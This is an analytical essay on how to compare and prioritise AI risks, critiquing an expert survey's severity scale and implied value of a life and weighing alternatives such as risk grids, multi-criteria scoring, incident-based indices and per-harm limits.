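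For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organizations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

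| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% to 19% | 11% |

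The 17% figure for misalignment is inferred by adding back the 8 percentage points that mitigations removed. The range for inequality and unemployment is also inferred. Their chance of causing a catastrophe was 11% with mitigations, and the largest reductions for any risks were 8 to 10 points, so the business-as-usual figure is probably no higher than 19%.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm at 12%, and none fell below 5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as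 independent, with exactly a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The levels may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists usually give higher figures than superforecasters. The order of the top risks is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

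The experts also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### Whether $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths

A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, but at $10 million a life, the deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial loss. Dividing the lowest financial loss at each severity level by the lowest number of deaths gives the dollar value per life that the scale implies.

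| Level | Deaths, from | Financial loss, from | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

All three prices are far below the $14.2 million that US regulators use, and the price drops tenfold at the top level. An epidemic that killed 900,000 people would rate as severe, one level below a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

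The original threshold was even lower, at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after testing the scale on six experts, because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. But the severe level stops at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. The researchers warn that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They regard some imprecision as unavoidable when a single scale has to cover 24 risks.

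This could raise economic harms in the ranking. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a financial loss alone could set the rating. If each laid-off worker loses 1.4 years of earnings at $40,000 a year, about 1.8 million layoffs cost $100 billion, which would make a fairly ordinary recession count as a catastrophe.

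Two kinds of harm can have similar chances of catastrophe but very different expected losses. With mitigations, weapons and cyberattacks have a 12% chance of catastrophe, and inequality and unemployment have an 11% chance. If every weapons catastrophe killed 1 million people, with each life valued at $10 million, and every labor catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected losses would be $1.2 trillion and $11 billion. The first is more than 100 times the second.

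Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions." But the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks also includes purely financial disasters, and the ratings don't show which kind of harm the experts had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey put the yearly chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or about 1.5% over five years. Either the Delphi panel was much more worried about mass death than the survey's respondents, or most of its 21% came from other kinds of harm.

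It is also unclear whether $100 billion refers to a single event or to smaller losses added up over five years. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime, which would pass $100 billion in 18 months. An expert who added up losses and accepted that estimate would have put the chance of catastrophe near 100%. But the survey ended before Mythos Preview existed, so the panel may simply have expected less damage.

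The scale has the opposite problem for loss of control, because its top level has no upper limit. At $10 million a life, human extinction would be 800,000 times as bad as a $100 billion loss, but both count as catastrophic. An expert who thought any catastrophe from misalignment would probably mean extinction had no way to record this.

### Averaging the levels

Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean treats the levels as the numbers 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic scores 2.55.

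The method treats each step up the scale as equally large, but the financial thresholds rise a hundredfold from minor to substantial and a thousandfold from severe to catastrophic. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both score 3. If each level is valued at its lowest loss, the first has an expected cost of $1 million and the second about $50 billion.

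The choice of measure also changes the real ranking. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for the highest mean severity at 3.49, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Misalignment is not in the top five, although it has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. People's overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by mean severity. This vote doesn't use the severity scale, so it can't show how much worse one risk is than another.

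A better survey would ask about each type of harm separately, for example the chance of more than 1 million, 100 million or 1 billion deaths, and the chance of losses above $100 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Readers could then choose their own dollar value for a life, or keep deaths and monetary losses separate. This would lengthen the questionnaire, and the experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios.

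### What the mitigation scenario leaves out

Experts estimated that mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 points for misalignment. These estimates are of limited use for setting a safety budget because Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the mitigations or their cost. They kept the description brief because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have swayed the answers without meaning much to the experts. Different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. A high risk can also fall by more percentage points than a low one, so a large reduction doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is easy to reduce.

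Suppose, for illustration, that the weapons measures cost $90 billion and the misalignment measures $40 billion. Each percentage point would then cost $10 billion for weapons and $5 billion for misalignment, so misalignment would look like better value despite the smaller reduction. But these are average costs, and a government that has already paid for the cheapest measures needs to know what the next billion dollars would achieve.

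### Likelihood and impact grids

Many governments compare different kinds of danger on a grid of likelihood against impact. In the 2020 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the likelihood bands run from below 0.2% in the next year to above 25%, and the top impact band starts at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. If the financial band starts at £10 billion, the implied price of a life is about £10 million. That is close to the US figure and more than a hundred times the price implied by the top level of the Delphi scale, so a shared scale doesn't have to undervalue deaths.

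A grid lets officials compare a flood with a cyberattack without putting a monetary value on either. But they still have to decide where each band begins, how to combine deaths with economic damage, and which version of each disaster to rate. The UK register rates a "reasonable worst case," which leaves out the most extreme outcomes. This is a serious omission for loss of control, where those outcomes may account for most of the expected harm. The 2023 edition lists AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it describes but does not place on the grid.

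Grids are poor guides to extra spending because their bands are wide. One UK band covers likelihoods from 5% to 25%. A program that cut the chance of an attack from 24% to 6% would leave the attack in the same band, while one that cut it from 5.1% to 4.9% would move the attack down a band.

The US Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 estimated how often each type of disaster happens and reported deaths, injuries, economic losses, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage separately, so readers could apply their own priorities. The Department of Homeland Security still had to decide what was serious enough to include, and it set the threshold at $100 million of losses for an earthquake and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Frequencies and losses in natural units, such as deaths or dollars, can support spending decisions if someone also estimates how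 much each program would reduce them. This approach would suit cybercrime much better than loss of control, which has no frequency to record.

At the request of Congress, the US research organization RAND compared the risks from asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). RAND considered threats to the stability of societies and ecosystems as well as deaths. It judged that the risks from asteroids and volcanoes were steady and that the other four were likely to grow over the next decade.

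RAND also pointed out that AI could worsen the dangers of nuclear war and pandemics, a link that a grid would hide by rating each risk separately. RAND avoids false precision by describing the quality of the evidence along with the risk. Deciding what counts as a global catastrophe is still a value judgment, and that judgment excludes most labor disruption from the start. Knowing that a risk is growing may justify more research into it, but a government still wouldn't know how much the next dollar of prevention would achieve.

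### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria analysis scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. In the invented example below, a higher score means more expected harm.

| | Lost income | Deaths | Lost self-government | Total with weights of 50%, 30%, 20% | Total with weights of 20%, 40%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor disruption | 80 | 10 | 20 | 47 | 28 |
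| Weapons misuse | 20 | 70 | 10 | 33 | 36 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 60 | 90 | 41 | 62 |

With the first set of weights, labor disruption is the worst harm. With the second, it is the least bad and loss of control is the worst, although the scores are the same.

This method is attractive mainly because it can include self-government, which has no market price. But the weights still imply prices. Suppose 100 points stand for $1 trillion on the lost-income scale and 100,000 expected deaths on the mortality scale. A life is then worth $6 million under the first set of weights and $20 million under the second. If an analyst redefined 100 points as 1 million deaths and kept the first weights, the value of a life would fall to $600,000. Careful analysts therefore ask people to weigh specific changes, such as $1 trillion against 100,000 deaths, rather than ask whether income or life is more important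 in general.

Multi-criteria analysis can guide extra spending if analysts score policies instead of harms. Suppose that $5 billion would cut either the income score for labor disruption by 8 points or the death score for weapons misuse by 5. With the first weights, these cuts are worth 4.0 and 1.5 points, so the money should go to workers. With the second weights, the cuts are worth 1.6 and 2.0 points, so the money should go to preventing attacks. A government could publish both results and let elected officials defend a set of weights.

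### Indices built from past incidents

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms using severity labels that people have attached to past AI incidents in a public database. Its index uses only the order of the labels, so nobody has to say how many times worse a severe incident is than a moderate one. It adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly a harm's incidents are spread across the severity levels. Vei and colleagues found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated and concluded that these needed urgent action.

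*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the method to incidents with several severity ratings. A Lorenz zonoid is a geometric shape that generalizes the curve behind the Gini coefficient to several dimensions. The paper uses 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred effects across ten types of harm, which gives 44,940 ratings in all. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms had the highest concentration. Giudici and colleagues conclude that such patterns may help identify categories that deserve a closer look.

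Concentration is a strange basis for priorities because it doesn't measure total harm. If two harms have the same mix of mild and severe incidents, they have the same standard Gini coefficient, even if one has caused 10 incidents and the other 1,000. Treating the more concentrated harm as more urgent is therefore a value judgment, and so are the severity labels.

The data also miss much of what a government would want to compare. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents are mainly socioeconomic or environmental, compared with 567 involving malicious actors. When a company hires fewer graduates, there is no incident to report, and an irreversible loss of control has never happened. These indices are useful for spotting patterns in reported harm, but they can't guide extra spending because they don't include the cost or effect of safeguards.

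### A separate limit for each harm

A government could also set a maximum for each harm and refuse to let a gain on one make up for a breach of another. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system of separate limits for monitoring an AI system while people use it. They define risk, R, as the expected size of the harm and divide it among three parts of the system:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

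Each of the three parts has its own risk budget, and the system is acceptable only if all three stay within budget. When the AI system's behavior differs from CENTRY's predictions, CENTRY infers which part is the likely source and restricts it, for example by limiting the system's computing power.

These budgets are for sources of risk rather than types of harm, so CENTRY doesn't show how to compare a lost job with a lost life. Its definition of R assumes a loss function that already puts every outcome on one scale. Its mathematical guarantees also depend on well-calibrated estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget, which nobody has for loss of control.

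But a government could borrow the structure and give each harm a limit in its own unit. In an invented example, displaced workers could lose no more than 5% of their income after compensation, and the maximum chance per decade would be 1% for an attack that kills a million people and 0.1% for permanent loss of control. Choosing the limits would require value judgments, but nobody would need to put a price on self-government, and cheaper goods could not justify a chance of losing it above the limit.

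Separate limits make it clear what a government should do when it is breaking only one of them. They don't determine which to meet first when it can't afford to meet them all, or whether to go further once it has met them. To decide these things, officials need to compare what it costs to tighten each limit.

Suppose that lowering the limit on the probability of loss of control from 0.10% to 0.09% would cost the world $50 billion. If loss of control would kill all 8 billion people, the lower limit would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, at $62,500 each. If the last $50 billion spent on meeting the weapons limit prevented 10,000 expected deaths, at $5 million each, moving that money to preventing loss of control would save more lives. This comparison doesn't require a price for a life, but it does assume that an expected death counts the same in both cases. It would not work if people survived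 a loss of control, because officials would again have to decide how many deaths to treat as equally bad.
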